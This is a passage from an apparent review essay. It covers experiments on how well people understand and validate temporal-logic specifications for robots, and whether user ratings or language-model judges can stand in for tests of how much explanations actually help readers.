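| X(x) | next x | x holds in the next state |
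| x U y | x until y | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical measurements and time limits, so `G[0,30](x)` means that x holds at every step from 0 to 30.

Suppose that a robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home within 30 steps, without ever standing next to an opponent. It starts at home, and somebody writes this specification:

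```
G[0,30](not near_opponent) and F[0,30](at_flag) and F[0,30](at_home)
```

In words, the robot is never near an opponent, is at the flag at some point, and is at home at some point. That sounds like the task. But the robot is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the last condition before it has moved. It can walk to the flag, stay there, and still meet the whole specification. The repair is to put one condition inside another:

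```
G[0,30](not near_opponent) and F[0,15](at_flag and F[0,15](at_home))
```

Now the robot has to reach the flag within 15 steps and be home within 15 steps of some visit to it. This is a little stricter than the task, since it forbids a slow trip out and a quick trip back. A reader who pictures a sensible robot will probably approve the first version, because that robot would bring the flag home.

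### How trained people misread formulas

Readers have to know what the formula means before they can search for bad behaviours. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested this understanding in students taking an applied logic course and in researchers who had worked with LTL or at least seen it before. The project began after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

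Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. People translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula. The table shows how often their translations were wrong.

| | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
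| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Several of the errors would matter a lot in validation. Some people took "x until y" to mean that x must stop when y starts. If the rule for a train's doors were `locked U stopped`, they would think the doors must unlock when the train stops, but the formula allows the doors to stay locked forever. About half of the 2021 students mistakenly thought that y need never happen. This is understandable, because "wait here until I call" doesn't guarantee a call in everyday English.

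People also read an "always" into formulas that didn't contain one. The formula `obstacle => X(stop)` applies only to an obstacle in the first state, so a robot can satisfy it and still hit a later obstacle. To cover every obstacle, the formula needs a G ("always") around it. Four of the researchers made this kind of error about a single formula.

Another mistake came up when people had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". Four of the researchers' answers were on these lines:

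```
F(red and X(G(not red)))
```

The formula requires the light to be on at some moment and stay off after it, but the light can flash any number of times before then. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found the same error among people at a 2023 symposium on temporal logic and their colleagues. About a third of the formulas this group wrote were wrong, although some participants were answering under time pressure.

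The follow-up also reports a formula that sounds right when read aloud, "always green until always not green". Two students wrote it for a light that is on for a while and then goes off for good:

```
G(green) U G(not green)
```

If the light is on at the start, `G(green)` requires it to stay on forever. The only way to satisfy the formula is for the light never to come on.

Specialists can also make mistakes with such formulas. Greenman and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that nothing can satisfy `G(Red) U (not Red)`, but under their own definition of "until", any sequence that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because it has no earlier states in which `G(Red)` would have to hold.

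These tests used abstract lights and short formulas, and people had no software to help them. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary use of LTL is different. They have since used the misconceptions to build an online tutor, described in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026).

### Plain English with an exact meaning

One possible solution is to replace the symbols with ordinary words. Researchers at the University of Freiburg work on HanforPL, a language that does this. Each requirement is a sentence with a fixed logical meaning, such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues asked whether people's intuitive reading of such sentences agrees with that meaning.

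The analysis covers 36 people, mostly computer scientists and engineers. They looked at 68 diagrams showing when R, S and so on were true, and said whether each one fulfilled a requirement. Guessing would get 50% right. The 26 people with no training in the language got 75%, and the ten with some training got 79%, a difference that was not significant. Scores correlated strongly with experience in formal logic (0.65), but the correlation with experience in requirements engineering was weak and not significant (0.23).

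On four questions about sentences containing "once R becomes satisfied", only 11–17% of answers were right, well below the average. These scores are so far below 50% that people must have shared a misreading. In these diagrams, R was already true at the start. Most people seem to have assumed that it had just become true, but under the formal meaning, R becomes true only if the diagram shows it changing from false to true. Suppose the requirement is that once the emergency button becomes pressed, a siren sounds for at least five seconds. If the button is already down when the system starts, the siren does not have to sound, though most readers would think that it does. Training in logic hardly helped with these questions.

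Some people also interpreted "if" differently from its formal meaning. About a third thought that "if R holds, then S holds as well" means S cannot hold without R. On two questions of this kind, only one of the six people with little or no training in logic answered correctly.

The language itself contributes to these errors by using the same phrase in two ways. In one pattern, "holds after at most d seconds" means that a condition has to stay true from then on, and in another it only has to be true briefly. The researchers noticed this while preparing the study and left it in to see which meaning people preferred. Most people chose the brief meaning in the conditional sentence, where it was correct, but only 53% of answers were correct where the condition had to last.

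Henkel and colleagues interpret the results favourably because they had deliberately included many edge cases and the sentences most common in industry had high scores. This is a fair defence of the language for everyday communication, but it is less reassuring for validation, because a specification that permits something unwanted is likely to do so in an edge case.

### Judging whether a robot's rules are good enough

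The two studies of reading tested whether people could tell what a formula means or whether one behaviour satisfies it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people could tell if a specification is right. They first examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

Their experiment had 62 participants. Some were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited people from formal-methods research groups, who specialise in mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Everyone learned the STL notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game played on a grid, and practised with feedback. Each person then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team, which had to avoid the red players,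 reach a flag and bring it home. The red players never moved.

Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants judged an average of 13.6 out of 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give an expected score of 33%. Answering "valid" every time would give 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid. The average participant did better than random guessing but no better than approving everything. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 40% to just over 50%, so it excludes 33% but includes 50%.

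Participants' scores also varied much more than chance would explain. If everyone had guessed at random, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6 cases, but it was 6.1, so some people evidently could do the task fairly well.

Siu and colleagues showed people the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, and a decision tree. People tended to say afterwards that they preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although none had more than 49 symbols, which is short for a real robot's specification.

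People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. The 13 participants most familiar with formal methods were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Education was a significant predictor of scores in a regression with the other factors (p = 0.014), but its direct correlation with scores was not significant (p = 0.079).

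### The bias towards approval

Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Earlier experiments with the specification language Z found a similar tendency.

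Because there were three possible answers, someone guessing at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so a majority of wrong answers on invalid specifications does not by itself show a bias toward approving them. People who noticed a fault but chose the wrong one of the two kinds of invalidity also got no credit, which would lower scores on invalid specifications even without such a bias. The better evidence for a bias is that people did well on valid specifications, where random guessers would have been wrong just as often.

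Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people chose between two answers when matching formulas with sequences. In the group of 11 students, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones when the sequence satisfied the formula, but not when the sequence violated it. This fits a bias towards approval, though the group was small and each question covered only one sequence.

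The bias matters because an overall score can hide it. Suppose that half of the specifications in a test are valid. A reader who approves 90% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones scores 65%. A reader who is right 65% of the time on both kinds gets the same score but approves only 35% of the invalid ones. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on valid and invalid specifications separately. As another precaution, Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they cannot simply say yes.

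### Whether it helps to try out routes

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, working through several might help them judge it better. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with a simpler game. Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player, and participants judged whether a specification guaranteed this.

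One group only gave an answer. The other two used active learning, which here meant drawing routes on the grid before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it to answer "invalid". One of these two groups also had software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
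|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). The test statistic printed in the paper doesn't match this p-value, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, but the result is not close to significant either way. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it rules out a large benefit from drawing routes but not a modest one.

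The exercise may also have taught people a bad habit. They had to draw three winning routes to answer "valid", although three such routes do not show that a specification is valid. Without feedback, 34% of the routes that people drew broke the specification. When the specification was invalid, routes that satisfied it accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. Some people probably answered "invalid" correctly but for a bad reason, because they had drawn a losing route that the specification did not allow.

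One participant used a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant then checked whether it could miss the deadline. Validation requires this kind of search for a counterexample. An exercise that made everyone look for a losing route first would be a fairer test of active learning.

It is tempting to conclude that people improved from 45% to 65% between the two experiments, but the scores are not directly comparable:

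| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Score after correcting for guessing | 18% | 30% |
| Symbols in a specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |

The usual correction for guessing reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who seemed to have given up, judging mainly by how little time they spent, which probably raised the average. Their specifications were longer, but blue only had to reach a goal, not carry anything home. They found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval did not clearly reappear.

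### Whether tools can do the checking

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that nobody is supposed to validate them by eye. A model checker is a program that can search all the behaviours a specification allows and print one that breaks a stated goal. It would find the robot that stays at the flag. The researchers could also have used one to answer every question in both robot experiments, because they had exact conditions for winning. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that they treated these conditions as hard to write down so that they could stand in for vaguer aims such as "complete the task safely".

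This reply is convincing when someone has written the goal down correctly. But the goal is itself a specification that somebody has to validate. If the person who wrote the faulty flag formula gave it to the model checker as the goal, the checker would report that a robot standing at the flag had succeeded. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool won't reveal a misconception if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

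*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. Researchers had language models write programs along with proofs that the programs met their specifications, then inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals, so the proofs in those cases were correct but did not show that the programs did what people had intended.

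Tools can also support validation more directly by showing people examples of what a specification allows. Few researchers have tested whether people then catch more errors. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, note that few rigorous user studies have examined the output of programs that generate such examples. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports crowdsourced experiments in which minimal counterexamples seemed to help people reason about specifications in some cases and hinder them in others. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023) reports that engineers at Bosch felt more comfortable with explained counterexamples than with a model checker's raw output, though greater comfort does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

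More encouragingly, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic did well at interpreting and writing temporal-logic queries through an interface for searching video clips of an AI agent's behaviour. But they only had to describe behaviour they wanted to see, not decide whether a formula ruled out everything they didn't want.

Hurley and colleagues' experiment came closest to testing the defenders' reply, and its software brought no clear gain. But the software only checked routes that people had already thought of, and the hard part is thinking of the bad one. Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program search for bad routes instead. STL can measure how narrowly a route satisfies a specification, so the program could show people the routes that only just pass. A proper test would give this program to a random half of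 the participants and compare how many faulty specifications each half rejects.

Testing whether readers can tell if a specification is right is becoming more important as language models write more specifications. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that language models had derived from food-safety regulations, and all ten reported possible problems. But the study had no list of known errors to compare their comments with, so it cannot show how many errors they missed. Researchers could find out by planting errors in some of the specifications beforehand.

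## Can ratings or language-model judges replace a test on people?

Testing people takes time and money, because somebody has to write questions with known answers, recruit readers and pay them. Researchers therefore often use cheaper methods, such as asking people whether an explanation makes sense, having a computer score its correctness, or having a language model grade it. Any of these could replace a test only if it gave higher ratings to the explanations that help people perform better.

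### What "makes sense" leaves open

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a logic program that schedules nurses' shifts and explains its choices. If a manager asks why a nurse did not get a shift, the program makes a second schedule in which the nurse does get it, and reports which policies that schedule breaks. In one example, the program explains that if Howard had been given the day shift on 8 February, all possible schedules would violate policies, such as Yanni's preference for the day shift. A note adds that other schedules may violate different policies.

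Twelve people read this explanation. Nine said that it made sense, and the other three said that it did after they reread it. Yet five of the twelve wanted more information, including at least two of the nine for whom it had made sense at once. The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval around nine out of twelve (75%) runs from about 47% to 91%.

Nobody had to use the explanation. A test could have had readers say whether giving Howard the day shift would require moving Yanni to another shift. The note makes the answer no, but a reader who skipped it could easily say yes and still feel that the explanation made sense.

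The answers also don't show whether the explanation is true. In Howard's case, the search for a schedule reached its five-second time limit, so the program had not ruled out a schedule that gives him the day shift and breaks no policy. The phrase "all possible schedules" was therefore too strong. None of the twelve could have known this from reading the explanation, however well they understood it.

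### A difference that ratings missed

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared ratings with performance directly. Participants, recruited online, knew the rules of chess and practiced on puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When they made a mistake, a program recommended the best move. One group got only the move. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got the move with a useful explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Everyone then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

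| Explanations | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The score is 1/√(moves × seconds). A player who solves a puzzle in two moves scores 0.129 if it takes 30 seconds and 0.102 if it takes 48. People with useful explanations scored significantly higher on the test than people with empty ones (p = 0.024). But the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, or in how much they thought the explanations explained. A survey alone would not have shown that the useful explanations worked better.

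The study has several weaknesses. People given useful explanations did not do significantly better than people given none. The researchers removed 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They removed a similar share from each group, which is reassuring. However, the analysis seems to treat the remaining 208 attempts as independent, although only 70 people made them. The ratings came from 96 people, so the two measures partly describe different samples. With about 30 raters in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

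Ratings and performance can also agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Among four kinds of support, explanations by a language model led to the highest accuracy, and people also rated them highest for clarity and perceived understanding. Ratings therefore carry some information, but someone who has only the ratings cannot tell whether they agree with performance.

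### Correctness scored by a computer

Researchers can also measure how closely an explanation matches the model it explains, without involving readers. This measure doesn't help in judging a logic program that people see in full, because the program is the model and so matches perfectly even if nobody can follow it. The match can vary when the explanation is a translation or an approximation, such as a language model's summary of a program or a short rule set that imitates a neural network.

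In the heatmap study, Baer and colleagues tested how much correctness matters to readers. They divided 200 participants into four groups and showed each group heatmaps with a different degree of correctness. One group saw fully correct heatmaps, which highlighted exactly the part of the curve that decided the class. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the simulated AI's decision on 20 more.

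| Correctness | People | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Readers' accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. A developer could therefore improve a method's correctness from 55% to 70% with little or no gain in readers' accuracy. The comparison between 85% and 100% is inconclusive, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

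Average scores fell mainly because fewer people worked out the pattern at all. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%, though some people did with correct heatmaps. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or just failed to help.

People's ratings followed their performance only loosely. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 70% correct, 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although both groups did little better than guessing. Individual ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but the correlations were mostly close to zero otherwise. If this holds more widely, ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty, and readers usually cannot check whether it is.

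These heatmaps are feature attributions, not rules. They show which parts of the input a model used, but not how it used them. Even with a perfect heatmap, people had to discover for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other, which a rule would have stated. The levels at which accuracy dropped therefore cannot be applied to rule sets, where one wrong condition might affect a single case or nearly all of them.

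### Language models that explain programs and grade the explanations

The study closest to the earlier experiments on logic programs used language models for both jobs. For this 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues built LENS, a system that learns logic programs and explains them in plain English. They built it to replace the hand-written templates that produced the explanations in the Island Game and the sorting experiment. The name LENS does not appear in a later revision of the paper.

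The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good strategy is to choose the test that divides the suspected gates most evenly. The ILP system Hopper learned this strategy in five steps, from `exclusively_powers` to `optimal_test`, with later steps using predicates from earlier ones. Two language models trained on code then described the programs in English. A third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both from early 2025), combined their descriptions and gave the predicates everyday names, such as "Circuit Divider" and "Group Size Calculator". The Osnabrück students had to come up with such names themselves.

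DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also served as judges, marking each explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference answer written by a person. They rated LENS's explanations above those of a single model that worked directly from programs with placeholder names. They also rated LENS's explanations above the old templates, which they judged less accessible and less educational.

The judges' preference for LENS's explanations over the templates is weak evidence that people would learn more from them. The judges had instructions to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, all of which favour longer texts. The templates were captions, such as "You select this territory and obtain 2 pairs", for pictures that the judges apparently did not see. Explanations built from those captions and pictures had helped crowdworkers with two-move wins in the Island Game. Nobody had yet tested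 LENS's explanations on people.

The judges also missed mistakes. The method in one explanation was to count the gates before and after each test point and pick the most balanced point. This works if the gates form a single line but can fail if the circuit branches. The three judges gave this explanation 8, 6 and 9 out of 10. The researchers knew about the problem, so they read the top quarter of the explanations themselves and put technical correctness ahead of the judges' scores.

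Even so, one of the explanations they chose, as an earlier version of the paper prints it, seems to be wrong. It is about which gates a test clears of suspicion. Take this circuit, where C is a cable to which one can add power:

```
battery -> gate 1 --C--> gate 3 -> bulb
battery -> gate 2 -----> gate 3
```

A gate passes on current only if current reaches it through all its incoming cables, and exactly one gate is faulty. If the bulb lights up when someone adds power at C, gates 2 and 3 must be working, so the fault is in gate 1. The reference answer correctly separates the gates that lead only to C from all the others. The explanation instead separates the gates that get their power only from C. Gate 3 also gets power from gate 2, so according to the explanation it may still be faulty. Anyone who followed the explanation would have become worse at branching circuits. The mistake is easy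 to overlook because the explanation keeps the wording of the learned predicate `exclusively_powers` and only reverses what powers what.

### The trial on people

Participants took three short lessons on circuits and then answered 15 questions, five in each of three settings. They had to choose the best first test for finding a faulty gate in a circuit, a clog in a system of water pipes, or a number in an ordered list. The explanations covered only circuits, so the other two settings tested whether people could transfer the strategy.

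The score measured how much information the chosen test would provide:

```
p     = smaller group of suspects / all suspects
score = -p x log2(p) - (1-p) x log2(1-p)
```

With eight suspects, a test that divides them into four and four scores 1. A division into two and six scores 0.81, and one into one and seven scores 0.54. The researchers also rescaled each question so that the best available test scored 1. The score is a sensible measure of information, but mediocre choices still score fairly well, which makes it harder to see whether one group has understood the strategy better than another.

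The revised paper analyses 144 people in groups of 40, 42 and 62. It compares learning without explanations, with the language models' explanations, and with concise explanations by experts. The planned tests found no significant effect in any setting (p = .32 for circuits, .85 for water pipes and .41 for lists). The earlier version, which analysed 83 people, had also found no significant effect in any of its three results. Its test statistics are so large that the analysis must have counted single answers rather than people, which normally makes it easier to reach significance.

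With groups of this size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit remains possible. People did clearly better than chance, and they may have learned enough from the lessons and feedback that the explanations added little. The earlier analysis also left out 17 people who averaged more than a minute per question, and some of them may have been the most careful readers.

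Muggleton and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too wordy and that the judges did not mark them down for it. The explanation for choosing a test names four tools, lists what each does, gives four steps for applying them, and adds three reasons why a balanced division is best, while the human reference answer for the same task takes three sentences. Excessive wordiness would fit the cognitive window, but that theory also predicts no benefit when a task is easy, so it would fit almost any null result here.

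### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The main evidence for blaming wordiness comes from an exploratory analysis outside the planned tests. The researchers split people at the median by how well they had started. In the upper half, people given concise expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on the circuit questions than people given no explanations, a very large difference.

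A median split is crude because it counts someone just above the median as a good starter and someone just below as not, though the two hardly differ, and another sample would have a different median. The split also leaves only about 20 or 30 people in each group, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.7. In groups this small, a difference has to be at least about 0.6 to be significant, so significant differences tend to be overestimates.

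There are also 18 possible comparisons (two halves, three settings and three pairs of groups), and about one would be significant by chance alone. A difference of 1.08 is larger than chance usually produces even among 18 comparisons, so it deserves a follow-up. But a significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other does not establish that explanations help good starters in particular. The researchers would need to show that good starters gained significantly more than the rest.

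The result also would not prove that length was the problem. The experts' explanations were shorter than the language models', but they also had different authors, and at least one of the language models' explanations in the earlier version was misleading. To test the effect of length, researchers could have the experts cut the same explanations to a third of their length, then randomly assign half the readers to the original versions and half to the shortened ones.

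### Whether judges share people's taste for length

Other studies make it plausible that the judges accepted long explanations too readily. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and language models assessed explanations of why programs had failed. They largely agreed on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested what to do. But the models judged about 90% of the explanations brief enough, compared with 58% for people.

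However, people may favor longer explanations almost as much as language models do. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that ratings rose with word count, with a correlation of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Replacing LENS's judges with human raters might therefore have led to the same choice.

### Newer judges

The judges in the LENS study are now well out of date. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate explanations of predictions on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings had a fairly high correlation with people's, at 0.69. But the comparison was very narrow, because the 48 participants each rated six explanations of a single case.

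More importantly, the comparison is only between a model's ratings and people's ratings. If people's ratings fail to separate useful chess explanations from empty ones, a model that reproduces them perfectly will fail too. GPT-5.4's marks for faithfulness had almost no relation (−0.13) to a computed measure of whether the features an explanation calls important drive the prediction. The marks agreed much better with measures of how stable the explanation is, though this may only reflect the difference between two explanation methods.

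Language-model judges can give similar scores without matching people's ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two models' trustworthiness scores were strongly correlated (0.86), while a third model's scores agreed with neither. None of the three models' scores correlated significantly with the ratings in the user study.

The question a judge has to answer may matter as much as the model. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, explain why a set of rules had led to a refusal. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. It has too much money and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A model explained that the family's assets were over the limit, which is true. But if the family brings them under the limit and applies again, it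 will be refused again because of the home.

For the advice to work, the explanation has to mention something from every independent reason for the refusal. A computer can check this exactly, because the rules are explicit. Arunkumar V compared the result with the marks of three judges:

| Judge | Asked whether the reasons are correct | Asked whether acting on the explanation would work |
|---|---|---|
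| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Each figure is the chance that the judge gives a higher mark to an explanation that works than to one that doesn't, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84–89% of the explanations one of the top two marks, and so hardly distinguished between them. Two of the three judges did very well when asked about the outcome.

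The results are also encouraging for newer models as explainers. In cases with several reasons, the five strongest models gave explanations that could lead to a different decision 92–99% of the time, compared with 23–70% for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every reason helped the weaker models considerably, although it made their explanations longer. Length is not always a fault, since leaving out the home makes an explanation shorter but worse.

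No applicants took part in the study, so it cannot show whether a family would understand a list of four reasons or know what to do about them. Only the exact check revealed that Qwen3.8-27B was a poor judge of outcomes, and comprehension has no such check. Finding out whether a model can predict which explanations people will understand therefore requires testing people first.

### A language model as the test-taker

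A model could also take the test instead of giving marks. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 stood in for a person and tried to predict another model's answers. On one set of questions, its accuracy rose from 45% to 59% when it was given the other model's explanation. Much of this rise came from GPT-4.1 answering more questions, as may also have happened in the chemistry experiment. It made a prediction on 61% of the questions without the explanation and 76% with it, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 73% to 77%.

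The study also checked how often the model and people gave the same predictions. This check is essential because a model can make different mistakes from people. Students lose their place in a recursive program, crowdworkers read "and" loosely, and anyone may forget the seventh condition of a rule. A language model with the whole text in its input may have none of these problems. It could correctly answer every question about a program that most readers can't follow, or score equally well on two programs when people find one far easier.

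For learned logic programs, nobody appears to have repeated the LENS trial with explanations by newer models. Newer models would probably make fewer technical mistakes, but that doesn't mean they would explain the halving strategy in three sentences, or that people would then choose better tests.

### When to ask for ratings

Ratings are the right measure when the claim is about people's opinions. If a hospital wants to know whether nurses will accept an automatic schedule, or find its explanations patronising, it should ask them. Pazzani and colleagues wanted to know whether neurologists would be willing to follow a decision list, and a rating of willingness measures that directly. A designer can also use ratings to choose between two formats that people use equally well, since there is no reason to impose the one they dislike.

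They are also useful for improving an explanation before a test. One of the twelve people who read about Howard's shift wrote that the explanation should include all the reasons for the decision instead of a note that there may be others. A score would not have revealed this specific complaint, which the researchers can act on. Judges can help at the same stage by sorting through hundreds of drafts, as they did for LENS, as long as someone who knows the subject checks the drafts they rate highly.

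A team that needs to compare many explanations could also test people on a small random sample, then check whether ratings or a language-model judge's scores rank those explanations in the same order as the test results. If either does, that measure is a reasonable guide to the remaining explanations, for those readers and that task. The sample should include some faulty explanations, because Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were correct.
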